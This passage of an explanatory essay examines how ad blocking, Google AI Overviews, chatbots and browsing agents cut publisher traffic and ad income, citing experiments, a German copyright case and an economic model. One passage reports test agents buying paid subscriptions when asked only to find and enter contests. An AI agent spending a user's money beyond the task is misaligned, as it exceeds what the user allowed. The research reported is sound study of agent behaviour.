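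Springer then turned to copyright. It argues that a web page's code is a computer program, which nobody may alter without permission. When a browser opens a page, it converts the code into temporary structures in memory that record the page's elements, their styling and what to draw. A blocker changes those structures, which Springer says alters its program. Two Hamburg courts rejected the claim. The appeal court reasoned that the blocker left Springer's files untouched and affected only how the program ran.

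On July 31, 2025, the Bundesgerichtshof set aside this part of the appeal ruling and sent the case back to Hamburg. In *Werbeblocker IV* (2025), the judges objected that the appeal court had assumed the pages were protected programs without establishing what those programs consisted of, so it could not properly explain why the blocker left them intact. They also objected that the appeal court contradicted itself by finding both that the blocker merely influenced how the program ran and that it directly changed code. The decision does not hold that ad blockers infringe copyright.

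The appeal court must now decide whether the instructions that a browser generates from a page can count as protected code. A 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a dispute over cheat software for a Sony games console, may help eyeo. It limited protection to a program's source code and object code and excluded what the program does. IPKat's *To block or not to block, that is the question* (2025) sets out defences eyeo would still have if Springer won on this point. Making a page publicly available online may imply consent to copies that display it differently. Blocking may also count as part of using the page for its intended purpose, and EU law exempts some temporary copies. The Hamburg court does not appear to have ruled again as of late 2026.

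FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2025), from a free-software campaign group, calls the suit an attack on people's control over their own browsers. A ruling for Springer could affect Adblock Plus and any other tool that changes a page inside the browser, including a blocker that uses a language model. It would matter less to a service that copies the page to its own servers and writes an answer from it, because that service doesn't change the page in the reader's browser.

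### Readers who never arrive

Some of these economic effects should also apply to language models. People benefit at first because they get the text without the advertising, but the sites lose income, which may later lead to fewer or worse pages. Small sites that rely on automated advertising are again the most exposed.

The biggest difference between ad blocking and language models is that a person with an ad blocker still visits the site. The publisher can detect the blocker and put up a wall that asks for something in return. At Forbes, nearly half of visits to the wall in its first 20 days ended with the reader allowing advertisements. The newspaper readers whom Yan and colleagues studied came back more often once they had a blocker, and frequent readers are the people most likely to subscribe. eyeo reports that 73% of people who block ads were at least fairly willing to register or sign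 in to read an article, against 62% of other people, although people who say this in a survey may not do it. Someone who reads a generated answer and stops there never loads the page, so the publisher can't show them a wall or a subscription offer.

The arguments in defence of ad blocking also apply less well to generated answers. People install a blocker because they dislike advertisements, so the readers who still see a site's advertisements may be those most likely to respond to them. A search engine that puts an answer above its results shows it to everyone, including people who would have clicked on an advertisement. A site can also try to win back blocker users by showing fewer and better advertisements, but that won't reach people who have stopped opening its pages.

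## Answers that replace the visit

Google shows AI Overviews to people who never chose to use a language model. When someone searches, Google's software determines whether to add a generated summary. If it does, it selects relevant pages and passes them to a lightweight version of Gemini, Google's language model, which writes the summary. The summary usually appears above the ordinary results, with links to pages it drew on. A chatbot that can search the web works in much the same way, except that people have to go to the chatbot.

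Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025 and compared the links in its AI overviews with those on the ordinary first page. An overview listed 9.2 sources on average and the first page listed 8.8, but the two had roughly three pages in common. Their average Jaccard overlap, the number of shared pages divided by the number that appear on either list, was 0.18. A publisher at the top of the ordinary results may therefore get no link in the overview above them.

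Overviews appeared on 51.5% of a representative set of real queries. The rate was 17.4% for product keywords typed into a shop's search box and 94.6% for complicated questions taken from a Reddit forum, the kind many free pages exist to answer.

### Why the effect on visits was uncertain

An overview can replace a visit to a website or lead to one that would not otherwise have happened. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, call these the replacement effect and the discovery effect. Someone who wants to know when a war ended reads the date in the overview and leaves. But someone who wants to know what it is like to live in Paris may open a link to a long discussion that they would never have found in the ordinary results.

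Before AI overviews existed, the evidence leaned towards the view that news aggregators helped readers discover publishers' sites more than they replaced visits. Publishers lost visits when Google News dropped Associated Press stories, an episode Chiou and Tucker studied, and when it closed in Spain in December 2014. The Spanish closure cut news reading there by about 20%, according to a study by Athey, Mobius and Pál that Zhang and colleagues review. The effect was weaker in Germany, where Google began asking publishers to opt in in October 2014. Calzada and Gil found a significant fall in visits there mainly among the outlets that did not opt in.

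A headline gives people a reason to open the story, though, and a finished answer may not. Overviews could still help publishers in two ways: through the links inside them, or by encouraging people to search more often. The number of visits that a search engine sends out is

visits = searches × clicks per search

so a fall in clicks per search does no harm if the number of searches rises enough. Google has argued along these lines. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, from August 2025, it says that people are searching more than ever and that total clicks from its ordinary results to websites have been "relatively stable". It has not published the data behind that statement.

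The first widely quoted figures came from the Pew Research Center, which followed almost 70,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports Pew's finding that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. They ended the session on 26% of searches with a summary and 16% of those without.

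Google objected that Pew had used a "skewed queryset". The objection was reasonable in principle, because Google chooses which queries get an overview. If it mostly chooses simple factual questions, people might have clicked less on those even without an overview.

### Hiding the overviews from some people

Random assignment deals with this objection. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had people install a Chrome extension that could change Google's results page before they saw it. They recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepted only those who used Google and Chrome on a desktop computer and had browsed a reasonable amount in the previous 20 days. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 entered the experiment. The researchers also removed 19 people who worked for Google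 rating search results, according to PPC Land. They recorded each participant's searches for two weeks in January and February 2026.

The extension assigned each person at random to one of three groups:

- 396 people saw Google as it normally is.
- 374 people saw Google without AI Overviews. The extension deleted each overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

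The extension also recorded when Google had tried to show an overview to someone in the second group. The researchers could therefore compare searches that triggered an overview according to whether people saw it. Searches that triggered no overview served as a check, since the extension changed nothing on those pages.

Google produced overviews for about 42% of searches. These are the results in the April 2026 draft, where a click means a visit to an outside website through an unpaid link anywhere on the page, including inside the overview:

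| Measure | Normal Google | Overviews hidden | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, overview triggered | 0.38 | 0.61 | – |
| Clicks per search, no overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 | – |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Searches without a click, overview triggered | 72% | 54% | – |
| Searches without a click, all searches | 60% | 50% | 70% |

On searches where Google showed an overview, people clicked 38% less than they would have without it. The small difference on other searches could easily be due to chance, which suggests the two groups were otherwise alike. After slight changes to the sample, the June revision, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (2026), reports a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in searches without a click.

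Pew's method also seems less misleading than Google claimed. With the overviews hidden, people clicked almost as often after searches that would have triggered one (0.61) as after other searches (0.66). Comparing the two kinds of search within the normal group, as Pew did, gives a 40% fall in clicks, very close to the experimental result.

More than 80% of overviews appeared at the very top of the page, and these accounted for nearly all of the effect on clicks. Hiding overviews that appeared lower down made no difference. This doesn't prove that moving overviews down would restore the clicks, because Google decides where to put them, and people may be asking different questions when it places them lower.

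The highest ordinary result lost the most clicks. People clicked it on about 12% of searches with an overview at the top, against 23% with the overview hidden, a loss of nearly half. This partly explains why some industry estimates of the loss are higher. *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, covers only the top result. Ahrefs also had to estimate what the click rate would have been without overviews, using the change in click rate for queries that didn't trigger them.

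### What stayed the same

Hiding the overviews did not detectably change how often people searched. Over the two weeks, the normal group averaged 98 searches each and the group without overviews about five fewer, a difference well within chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but the total number of clicks already includes clicks from any extra searches. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made about 16 visits to outside sites, and people for whom it was hidden made about 23.5. So publishers as a group lost visits, at least among these participants.

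Clicks on advertisements didn't change either, but there were only about two for every hundred searches that triggered an overview, so the experiment could have missed a small change.

Google has said that overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", visits in which someone grabs a fact and leaves at once. If so, the extra visits made by people without overviews should have been worse on average. PPC Land reports that the revised paper compared how often people in each group pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they stayed. None of these differed between the groups, so by these measures the lost visits were about as good as the ones that remained.

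Informational searches made up 71% of the sample and showed a clear loss. The researchers found no reliable effect for searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something, but they had far fewer of these to study.

At the end of the study, both groups rated Google about equally on overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding things, with roughly 4 out of 5 for the first two. Over 95% of participants either hadn't noticed any change to the page or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take traffic from publishers without improving search for users. I would be more cautious, because a person who gets an answer without opening a page probably saves a little time, and a five-point rating given two weeks later may not capture that.

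 The ratings did respond to bigger changes, since people sent to AI Mode scored Google about a point lower.

The experiment's participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers, while most searches now happen on phones. The preregistered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), called for about 1,500 people. Fewer took part, so small effects were harder to detect than the researchers had intended. The experiment also lasted only two weeks, which is too short to show how habits change over years. It is still by far the best evidence on how an overview affects a search.

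### A percentage that people turn around

Overviews reduced clicks by 39.8%, and hiding them increased clicks by about two thirds, from 0.37 to 0.62 per search in the revised paper. Some reports get this backwards, including one on the marketing site Karooya, which says that hiding overviews increased clicks by 39.8%. The two percentages differ because they have different starting points. If something falls by a share *r*, reversing the fall takes a rise of *r* ÷ (1 − *r*), and 0.398 ÷ 0.602 is 0.66.

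Karooya makes the same mistake with searches that end without a click. Overviews raised these by 34.5%, so hiding overviews cut them by about 26%, not 34.5%.

The 39.8% figure applies only to searches that triggered an overview, not to all of a site's search traffic. Across all searches, people in the normal group clicked 19% less than people without overviews (0.52 against 0.64). Part of that gap comes from searches that triggered no overview, where the extension did nothing. Without that part, the loss is roughly 15%. The loss will grow if Google shows overviews on more searches.

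### When the whole results page is a conversation

AI Mode sent out even fewer visits in the experiment, as might be expected because it has no ordinary list of results. People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search, 31% fewer than the normal group. This figure makes AI Mode look better for publishers than it was, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search. Someone who asked five follow-up questions and opened one page counted as one search with one click.

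The comparison is also weak because many people left the group. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a second one that added a code to their searches to make Google show plain web links. The people who remained were presumably more comfortable with generated answers than those who left, and may already have been less inclined to click. The researchers therefore treat these results as exploratory.

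The group also had to use AI Mode for every search, including those meant only to find a particular website. People who choose AI Mode probably use it mostly for questions. The people who stayed rated their satisfaction with it at about 2.9 out of 5, against 4.0 for normal Google, and the rating would probably have been lower if the others had remained.

### Wikipedia after the launch

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied what happened to a real website, which an experiment with a thousand people can't show. They looked at Wikipedia, which publishes monthly counts of the visits each article receives from search engines. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but it is the kind of factual site that a summary can most easily replace.

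The researchers relied on Google launching overviews at different times in different countries. Americans got them by default in May 2024, but ordinary search in Germany and France did not include them at any point that year. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe. The researchers matched 499,927 English articles with German articles on the same subjects, and 530,873 with French ones, and followed them from December 2023 to December 2024. If overviews had no effect, search visits to the two articles in each pair should have risen and fallen roughly together.

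Visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million fewer visits a month. An earlier version of the paper put the loss at about 15%, and Zhang and colleagues cite that outdated figure.

Several checks support the result. The researchers tested a false launch date of March 2024 and found no effect, which suggests that English Wikipedia wasn't already losing ground. A comparison with Japanese articles, ending before Google launched overviews in Japan, gave a larger fall of 16.5%, but the Japanese audience differs more from the English one and the period was shorter. The result holds if, without overviews, the English and German editions would have drifted apart by up to 40% of their largest divergence before the launch, but it may not hold if they would have drifted further. Another change affecting American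 readers in 2024 could also account for part of the fall.

The 40% loss is from the experiment, which measured only searches where Google had produced an overview. The 5% loss is the Wikipedia study's average over all search visits, most of which never involved an overview. Most readers outside the United States didn't have the feature at first, some people use other search engines, and Google shows overviews on only some queries.

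A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 40% of English Wikipedia's search visits come from Americans, 90% of those come through Google, and 42% of those searches trigger an overview that cuts clicks by 39.8%. The expected loss is

0.40 × 0.90 × 0.42 × 0.398 ≈ 0.06

or 6%, close to what Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found. The 42% is the least certain input. It comes from early 2026, and overviews were probably less common in 2024. Other audits put them at about 18% of searches, which would give an expected loss of only 2.6%. On the other hand, people often reach Wikipedia by asking the factual questions that trigger overviews, and Google extended the feature to Britain and India in August 2024, which exposed more readers of English. The two studies are therefore broadly compatible, although the calculation can't show that they agree exactly.

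Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan offer other possible reasons for the gap, including that Wikipedia may lose less than other publishers and that people who volunteer for an experiment may be unusually active. Their figure also leaves out the other pages a reader would have opened after arriving from a search.

### Being cited

Overviews send some visits to the pages they cite. Agarwal and Sen write that links inside the overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. The count of 0.38 clicks per search includes clicks on these links, so they made up for only a small part of what was lost to the overviews.

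People click more often on pages that Google's AI overview cites than on pages it doesn't. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery* gives figures from Seer Interactive, a marketing agency. People clicked on a page about 2.1% of the times it appeared in the results when the overview cited it, 0.9% when the overview didn't cite it, and 3.3% when there was no overview. Google may tend to cite pages that people would have clicked anyway, so this doesn't show that a citation more than doubles a page's clicks. The figures do suggest that even cited pages usually get fewer clicks than they would have without an overview.

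Some sites depend on links in Google's AI features more than others. One site that opted out of these features estimated that they had supplied 21% of its Google clicks, according to Southern's *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (2026). The estimate doesn't show how many clicks the site would have had if AI Overviews had never existed. Better evidence should follow, because Google began showing site owners their clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode at the start of December 2026. Southern's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (2026) reports an early check of ten sites, in which the click rate from these features was less than half the rate from ordinary search.

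The strongest evidence for discovery comes from Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums. Google doesn't let overviews cite forums devoted to adult material, although they still appear in its ordinary results, so Zhang and colleagues used these forums as a comparison group. They followed 105,012 forums from January 2024 to July 2025. After overviews spread to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other forums rose by 12.0% relative to the adult forums, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

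The gains were more than twice as large in forums built around opinions, advice and personal experience as in those that mostly hold facts. This fits the idea that a summary can replace looking up a fact but not reading a conversation. When Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, the experience-based forums' additional gain in comments disappeared, and their additional gain in commenters fell by 59%. People can ask AI Mode follow-up questions, so they may have less need to read the discussion.

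However, a forum can attract more commenters while fewer people read it, so a rise in comments does not show a rise in visits. Reddit is an unusual publisher because it has a data-sharing agreement with Google and is one of the sites that overviews cite most often. Adult forums are an imperfect comparison, because anything else that helped general forums but not adult ones from August 2024 would look like an effect of overviews.

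*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) shows how comparing sites before and after ChatGPT can mislead. It compared 26 forums where people seek information with 90 hobby forums, then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. The two kinds of forum were already drifting apart, at rates as large as the effects other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues tested for earlier trends and found none that worried them, but a gain of 12% is too small to rule out drift.

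### People who ask a chatbot instead

Overviews change what happens after a search, but a chatbot can replace the search, so the person never sees a results page with links to click. Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht studied this using the desktop browsing of more than a million Americans in 2022 and 2023. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they compared 2,041 people who started using ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Bard in that period with people who had not yet started.

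The chatbot users' searches did not change for about five months, then began to fall, eventually by 21.7%. Searches containing words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, while people kept using search engines to find particular websites. The researchers think people needed the first few months to learn which questions a chatbot could answer well.

Traffic to the 500 largest websites did not change significantly, but traffic to the small sites that together make up the last quarter of browsing fell by 41.8%. Small sites are also the least able to withstand losing visits, as the research on ad blocking showed. But people who take up chatbots early differ from those who wait, and may have been changing their habits for other reasons. The tools were also much worse then, so the figures are a poor estimate of the effect now.

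The traffic-measurement company Similarweb estimates that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, according to *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026). Google searches could still have fallen, because someone who asks a chatbot half of their questions and types the rest into Google counts as a user of both.

### How many searches now end without a click

The broadest measure is the zero-click share, the proportion of searches that end without the person opening any result. SparkToro's *In 2026, Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) puts it at 68% in the United States for January to April 2026, based on Similarweb's data. The equivalent figure for 2024 was 60%.

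According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows* (2026), 39% of Google searches ended with no further action and 29% led to a new search, which may have ended in a click. The remaining 32% produced a click, but some of those clicks went to advertisements or to Google's own services, such as YouTube and Maps. Other websites received 232 clicks per thousand searches, down from 360 in 2024.

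Overviews alone don't explain these numbers. In 2016, long before overviews, about 45% of searches ended without a click, partly because Google had been showing weather forecasts, sports scores and short answers on its own page for years. SparkToro also changed data suppliers between its studies, and its founder calls the comparison over time "a bit of apples and oranges". The company sells audience-research software, and its founder is publishing a book about marketing without clicks.

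Search Engine Journal reports that Datos, another supplier, found that 40% of American searches sent a click to the open web in June 2026, far more than 232 in a thousand. It was still the lowest figure Datos had recorded. Both panels show the share falling, but a publisher shouldn't rely much on either exact number.

AI Mode played little part in the figures for early 2026, when SparkToro found that only 0.34% of searches reached it. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that it accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data in October. The two figures probably weren't calculated in the same way, so the true growth may be less than the twentyfold increase they suggest.

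## Agents that load pages nobody looks at

Unlike an overview or a chatbot's answer, an agent may still visit the publisher's site, although no person sees the page. Whether the visit earns the publisher any money depends on how the agent's software opens the page.

### What happens to the advertisements

Some software never requests them. Programs such as ChatGPT-User usually fetch only a page's text, so they start no ad auction. They tend to announce themselves by name, according to Digiday's *WTF is headless browsing, and how are AI agents fueling it?*

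Agents that click buttons and fill in forms need a complete browser, so they load everything on a page, including the advertising scripts. The browser may run on the AI company's servers or on the user's own computer, as with Anthropic's extension Claude for Chrome (*FP-Agent*, 2026). Toshit Panigrahi, who runs TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, told Digiday that websites do serve advertisements to ChatGPT's agent mode. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), a comparison of crawlers, found that browsing agents recorded more third-party tracking than other crawlers, including some that never appeared when people visited the same sites. This is consistent with Panigrahi's account, because trackers and advertisements both depend on scripts from outside companies, but the comparison didn't count billed impressions.

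Third, the browser may block the advertisements. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, uses Brave's blocking engine except in incognito mode (Windows Report, *Comet Browser Comes with Built-In Ad Blocker Powered by Brave’s Engine*). The blocker is on by default (TestingCatalog, *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot*). Comet's assistant works inside the browser, so the blocker presumably covers the pages it opens. OpenAI also planned an ad blocker for its browser, Atlas, but gave no date (Android Authority, *ChatGPT's Atlas browser is already prepping a post-launch glow-up*, 2025). It later decided to retire Atlas on August 9, 2026 and move the browsing features into ChatGPT (Tech Dev Notes, *Release notes (2026-07-09)*, 2026).

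The same task may or may not earn the publisher money, depending on which product the user chose and its default settings.

### Do agents notice advertisements?

An advertisement may have no effect on an agent even if it loads and someone pays for it. Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, tested this on a hotel-booking site they built with invented hotels. A banner at the top promoted one hotel, and a sponsored listing appeared among the ordinary results. The agents attempted ten tasks, such as booking "the cheapest romantic holiday", ten times each.

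Three of the agents were language models connected to Browser Use, an open-source program that passes a model the underlying structure of a page and carries out the clicks it chooses. The fourth was OpenAI's Operator, which works from screenshots. After the first round, the researchers replaced the text banner with a picture that had a clickable button on top, and ran the three Browser Use agents again. These are the clicks in 100 runs:

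| Agent | Banner, as text | Banner, as picture | Sponsored listing, first round | Sponsored listing, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 18 | 12 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 47 | 3 | 4 |
| Operator | 47 | – | 20 | – |

The agents often clicked advertisements. In 300 runs, the three Browser Use agents together clicked the text banner 147 times and made 136 bookings through it. They clicked the picture only 92 times, although Gemini was an exception to this pattern.

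The advertisements worked when they matched the request. When the user asked for something cheap, the agents almost always booked the cheapest hotel, at €139 a night, whatever the banner promoted. On two Valentine's Day tasks, the researchers added the word "Valentine's" to the picture in the sponsored listing. Claude booked that hotel in none of the 20 runs before the change and eight times afterwards. An agent can therefore pick up a relevant word from a picture, even if text is more reliable.

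There was no version of the site without advertisements, so it is hard to know how many bookings the banner caused. The promoted hotel also appeared in the ordinary listings, and the banner offered a real discount, from €289 to €202 a night, so a sensible person might have taken the offer too.

### Pictures of buttons and real buttons

The follow-up, *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025), used a working copy of the website of the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, an Austrian newspaper. Its ten tasks included subscribing, finding discount codes and summarising the sports news. For the subscription tasks, the agents used a strip at the bottom of the screen marked "Order Now" or the "Subscribe" link in the page header. They never clicked the large banners at the sides, which led to the same offer.

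The researchers then removed the strip and changed the side banners step by step. This is how many runs out of ten ended with a click on one:

| Side banner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture that works as a link | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with "Order Now" drawn in the picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with a real button on top | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Same, with a description in off-screen text | 9 | 10 | 10 |

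Web designers use off-screen text for blind readers, whose software reads the page aloud. Browser Use reads pages in much the same way, so if a banner is unintelligible through a screen reader, the agent can't understand it either. Operator, which looks at the screen, ignored the side banners in every version and always used the "Subscribe" link.

The agents also stopped looking early. When the researchers put a combined print and digital offer one screen further down and asked for discount codes, Claude found the offer in eight of ten runs, Gemini in one and GPT-4o in none. No agent reached a code ten screens down. An agent that stays near the top of a page may generate fewer impressions than a person because it never triggers the advertisements that load on scrolling. Only GPT-4o found a coupon code that appeared for two seconds in a video, and it did so once in ten runs because it happened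 to stay on the page long enough.

The agents sometimes bought subscriptions, which should worry users more than advertisers. The site offered a prize draw that required a paid subscription. When asked to find and enter any contests, GPT-4o and Claude bought the subscription in all ten runs, and Gemini did so in seven. The prompt included fake card details, which the agents could have read as permission to spend. The agents didn't buy a subscription for tasks that it only made easier, such as reading a paywalled article.

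These tests used 2025 models and ten runs per condition, and newer agents probably see pictures and scroll much better. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) found that agents clicked an item more often when it had a high-contrast background, was larger or stood near the top of the page, although they still relied heavily on its text. Advertisers now have less reason to assume that pictures have no effect on agents.

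### A price that averages people and agents

If agents load advertisements that nobody looks at, advertisers should pay less for every view. *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (Hasan, 2025) works out how much less. The title compares an agent's page view to a "lemon", or bad used car. In George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, buyers who can't tell lemons from good cars offer a price between what the two are worth.

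In the model, advertisers value a human view at *v* and an agent's view at zero. They know the agents' share of all views, *a*, but not which views those are. Competition between advertisers pushes the price to the average value of a view:

*p* = *v*(1 − *a*) + 0 × *a* = *v*(1 − *a*)

Suppose a thousand human views are worth $20 to advertisers, which is what the example page's four advertisements earn together. If agents make 30% of the views, the price per thousand views falls to $20 × 0.7 = $14. Advertisers still break even because they gain $6 per thousand human views and lose $14 per thousand agent views, and 0.7 × $6 = 0.3 × $14.

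The missing $6 comes from the 300 people in each thousand who sent an agent instead of reading the page themselves. Reliable labels on agents would let advertisers tell people from machines, but would not recover the money. Advertisers would pay the full rate of $20 per thousand for the 700 human views and nothing for the other 300, so the publisher would still earn $14.

Mixing agent and human views moves money between sites. If two sites have equal traffic, but agents make up 10% of views on one and 50% on the other, each earns $14 per thousand views at the average price. If agent views were labeled, the first would earn $18 and the second $10. A site with mostly human readers therefore has good reason to want agents identified, while a site full of agents does not.

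Hasan also fixes the total number of views, so every agent view replaces a human one. But agents may open pages that nobody would have visited otherwise, for instance when they compare thirty hotels instead of five. Suppose human views stay at 1,000 and agents add 429. Agents again make up 30% of views and the price is again $14 per thousand, but the site sells 1,429 views and earns $20. Publishers as a group then lose nothing, and the price per view is a misleading guide to their income.

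In the model, people send an agent whenever doing so benefits them, without counting what the publisher loses. If an agent's maker earns a profit *m* per use, people use agents too much whenever the value of a page view, *v*, is greater than *m*. A fee of *v* − *m* per use would correct this. If a page view is worth two cents and the profit is half a cent, the fee would be 1.5 cents. The publisher loses the same amount whether or not agents carry labels, so the fee corrects for the loss of human readers and has little to do with the lemons problem.

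### Tolls, blocking and collapse

Hasan next compares what happens when a publisher does nothing, blocks agents, or charges them a toll for each visit. The toll always gives the best result, but this finding depends heavily on the assumptions.

Let *s* be the site's share of all traffic, *τ* the toll, and *θ* a measure of how cheaply the site can collect it. Then

income with a toll = *sv*(1 − *a*) + *asτ* − *τ*² ÷ 2*θ*

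The first term is advertising income, the second is toll income and the third is the cost of collecting the toll. The best toll is *θas*, which adds ½*θa*²*s*² to the site's income. This gain is always positive because the cost of collection starts at zero and grows slowly, so a small toll brings in more than it costs to collect.

The formula also assumes that agents keep coming when the site starts charging. Hasan says this holds only up to a limit, which depends on how much worse the agent's next-best source would be. The example is an agent that needs the methods section of a particular paper in *Nature*. Most free pages are easier to replace. An agent looking for a pancake recipe can go to another site, and Hasan accepts that tolls might not be the best choice when good substitutes are available.

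Blocking also does badly, but for a different reason. Hasan assumes that advertisers can't verify that a site's remaining visitors are human, so they go on paying the average price of $14. When a site blocks agents, some of their users visit in person and the rest go elsewhere. If half visit in person, the site in the example gets 850 human views instead of 700 human and 300 agent views, and it earns $11.90, less the cost of the blocking software. If the site could prove that its visitors were human, it would earn $20 × 0.85 = $17. That is better than doing nothing, and better than a toll unless the toll brings in more than a cent per agent visit after costs.

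The last result is a tipping point, a share of views from agents beyond which even the most resilient publisher can't cover its fixed costs. Hasan assumes that at least one publisher makes money when there are no agents and that none could survive on tolls alone. Income changes smoothly between these two cases, so at some point it must fall below costs. A site that needs $12 per thousand views and collects no tolls would reach that point when agents made up 40% of its views.

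The model can't be used to find where the point lies for the web as a whole. It also keeps each site's share of traffic fixed, so readers don't move to the surviving sites when others close. In practice they would move, and the survivors would probably stay open longer.

### Is an agent's view worth nothing?

The hotel experiment contradicts the assumption that agents have no value to advertisers. A hotel would happily pay to reach an agent that has instructions to book a room and may book it through a banner. Hasan mentions shopping agents as a possible extension, and it is easy to add them. If an agent's view is worth *w*, then

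*p* = *v*(1 − *a*) + *wa*

If *w* is $5 per thousand, the price in the example is $15.50 instead of $14. *w* is probably close to zero for an agent that summarises the news, but an agent about to spend its user's money could be worth more than a casual human reader.

Labelling an advertisement may reduce its value to the advertiser when an agent reads the page. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that, in tests, shopping agents were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag and much more likely to choose one with an "Overall Pick" tag. Advertisers therefore have a reason to leave the "Sponsored" label off.

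That seems to be happening in the small market for advertisements aimed at agents' tools. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef and Montazer, 2026) examined 101,363 services that agents call through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside software. Only 0.57% of the services returned advertisements, and only 9.3% of those advertisements were explicitly labeled as sponsored.

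On July 28, 2026, the magazine *Time* began placing advertisements in the plain-text versions of its articles that it serves to about 70 AI agents, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026). The advertisements are short lists of questions and answers about a brand, labeled as sponsored. The first buyers were Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reports that the magazine charges a premium but won't disclose the price. *Time* argues that a fact that reaches a chatbot may shape answers for many people, whereas an ordinary advertisement reaches one.

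Perplexity blocked *Time*'s advertisements for AI agents within two weeks and called the practice deceptive, although the two companies have a licensing deal. It also warned publishers that using such advertisements could lower their sites' ranking in its search index, according to Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’*. One concern is that a model could repeat an advertisement's claim without the sponsored label, making it look like *Time*'s reporting. By filtering out an advertisement, an agent's maker can set *w* to zero for it.

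*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) sketches a system in which an agent would pass a publisher's advertisement on to its user, and the publisher would be paid once the user saw it. The paper concedes that AI companies have little incentive to do this, especially if they sell advertising themselves.

### The buyer who left Salon

Real advertisers don't have to accept an average price. They hire firms such as Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify to look for invalid traffic. The industry uses the term "general invalid traffic" for the kind that routine checks can catch, such as bots that identify themselves.

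IAS told Digiday for *When bots look like buyers* that it counts declared AI agents as general invalid traffic rather than fraud, so that advertisers don't pay for their views. Besides losing the income from those views, a site can lose income from its human readers. In late 2025, a mid-sized buyer stopped all its spending on the news site Salon after an IAS report flagged invalid traffic there. Justin Wohl, Salon's former chief revenue officer, who still worked for it on contract, blamed a spike in visits by AI agents. He complained that the buyer had also stopped advertising to the site's many human readers.

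This can't happen in Hasan's model, where advertisers see only the average share of agent traffic across the whole market. Once they can see each site's share, a site with 30% agent traffic may lose all of a buyer's spending instead of 30% of it. Other advertisers may fill the space, though probably at a lower price. This gives publishers a reason to keep quiet about agent traffic. One publishing executive told Digiday that the company planned to wait for advertisers to raise the subject.

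Salon is a single case, and Wohl had an interest in how people saw it. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for many independent sites, said his company had looked for this traffic and not found enough to matter. He called it "more fear right now than reality". DoubleVerify, however, recorded 86% more general invalid traffic in the second half of 2024 than a year earlier, and attributed the rise mainly to AI crawlers and scrapers.

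The checks also miss many bots. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* used records from three automated services that visit websites for purposes such as research and security. These bots received advertisements from thousands of brands over at least five years, including brands that appeared to be using bot-avoidance tools. One IAS tool labelled bots as human 17% of the time when they declared themselves to be bots, and 77% of the time when they didn't. Advertisers may not have paid for all of these advertisements, because firms can remove such impressions from the bill later. But Adalytics, which analyses advertising data for large companies, also found charges for declared bots in its clients' logs and invoices.

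### How many agents there are

Nobody has a good figure for *a*. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging machines for access, cites the security company Imperva's estimate that automated programs made 51% of web requests in 2024 and over 53% in 2025. Those figures include requests sent from one program to another and crawlers that never load an advertisement, so using either one as *a* in Hasan's formula would be a mistake.

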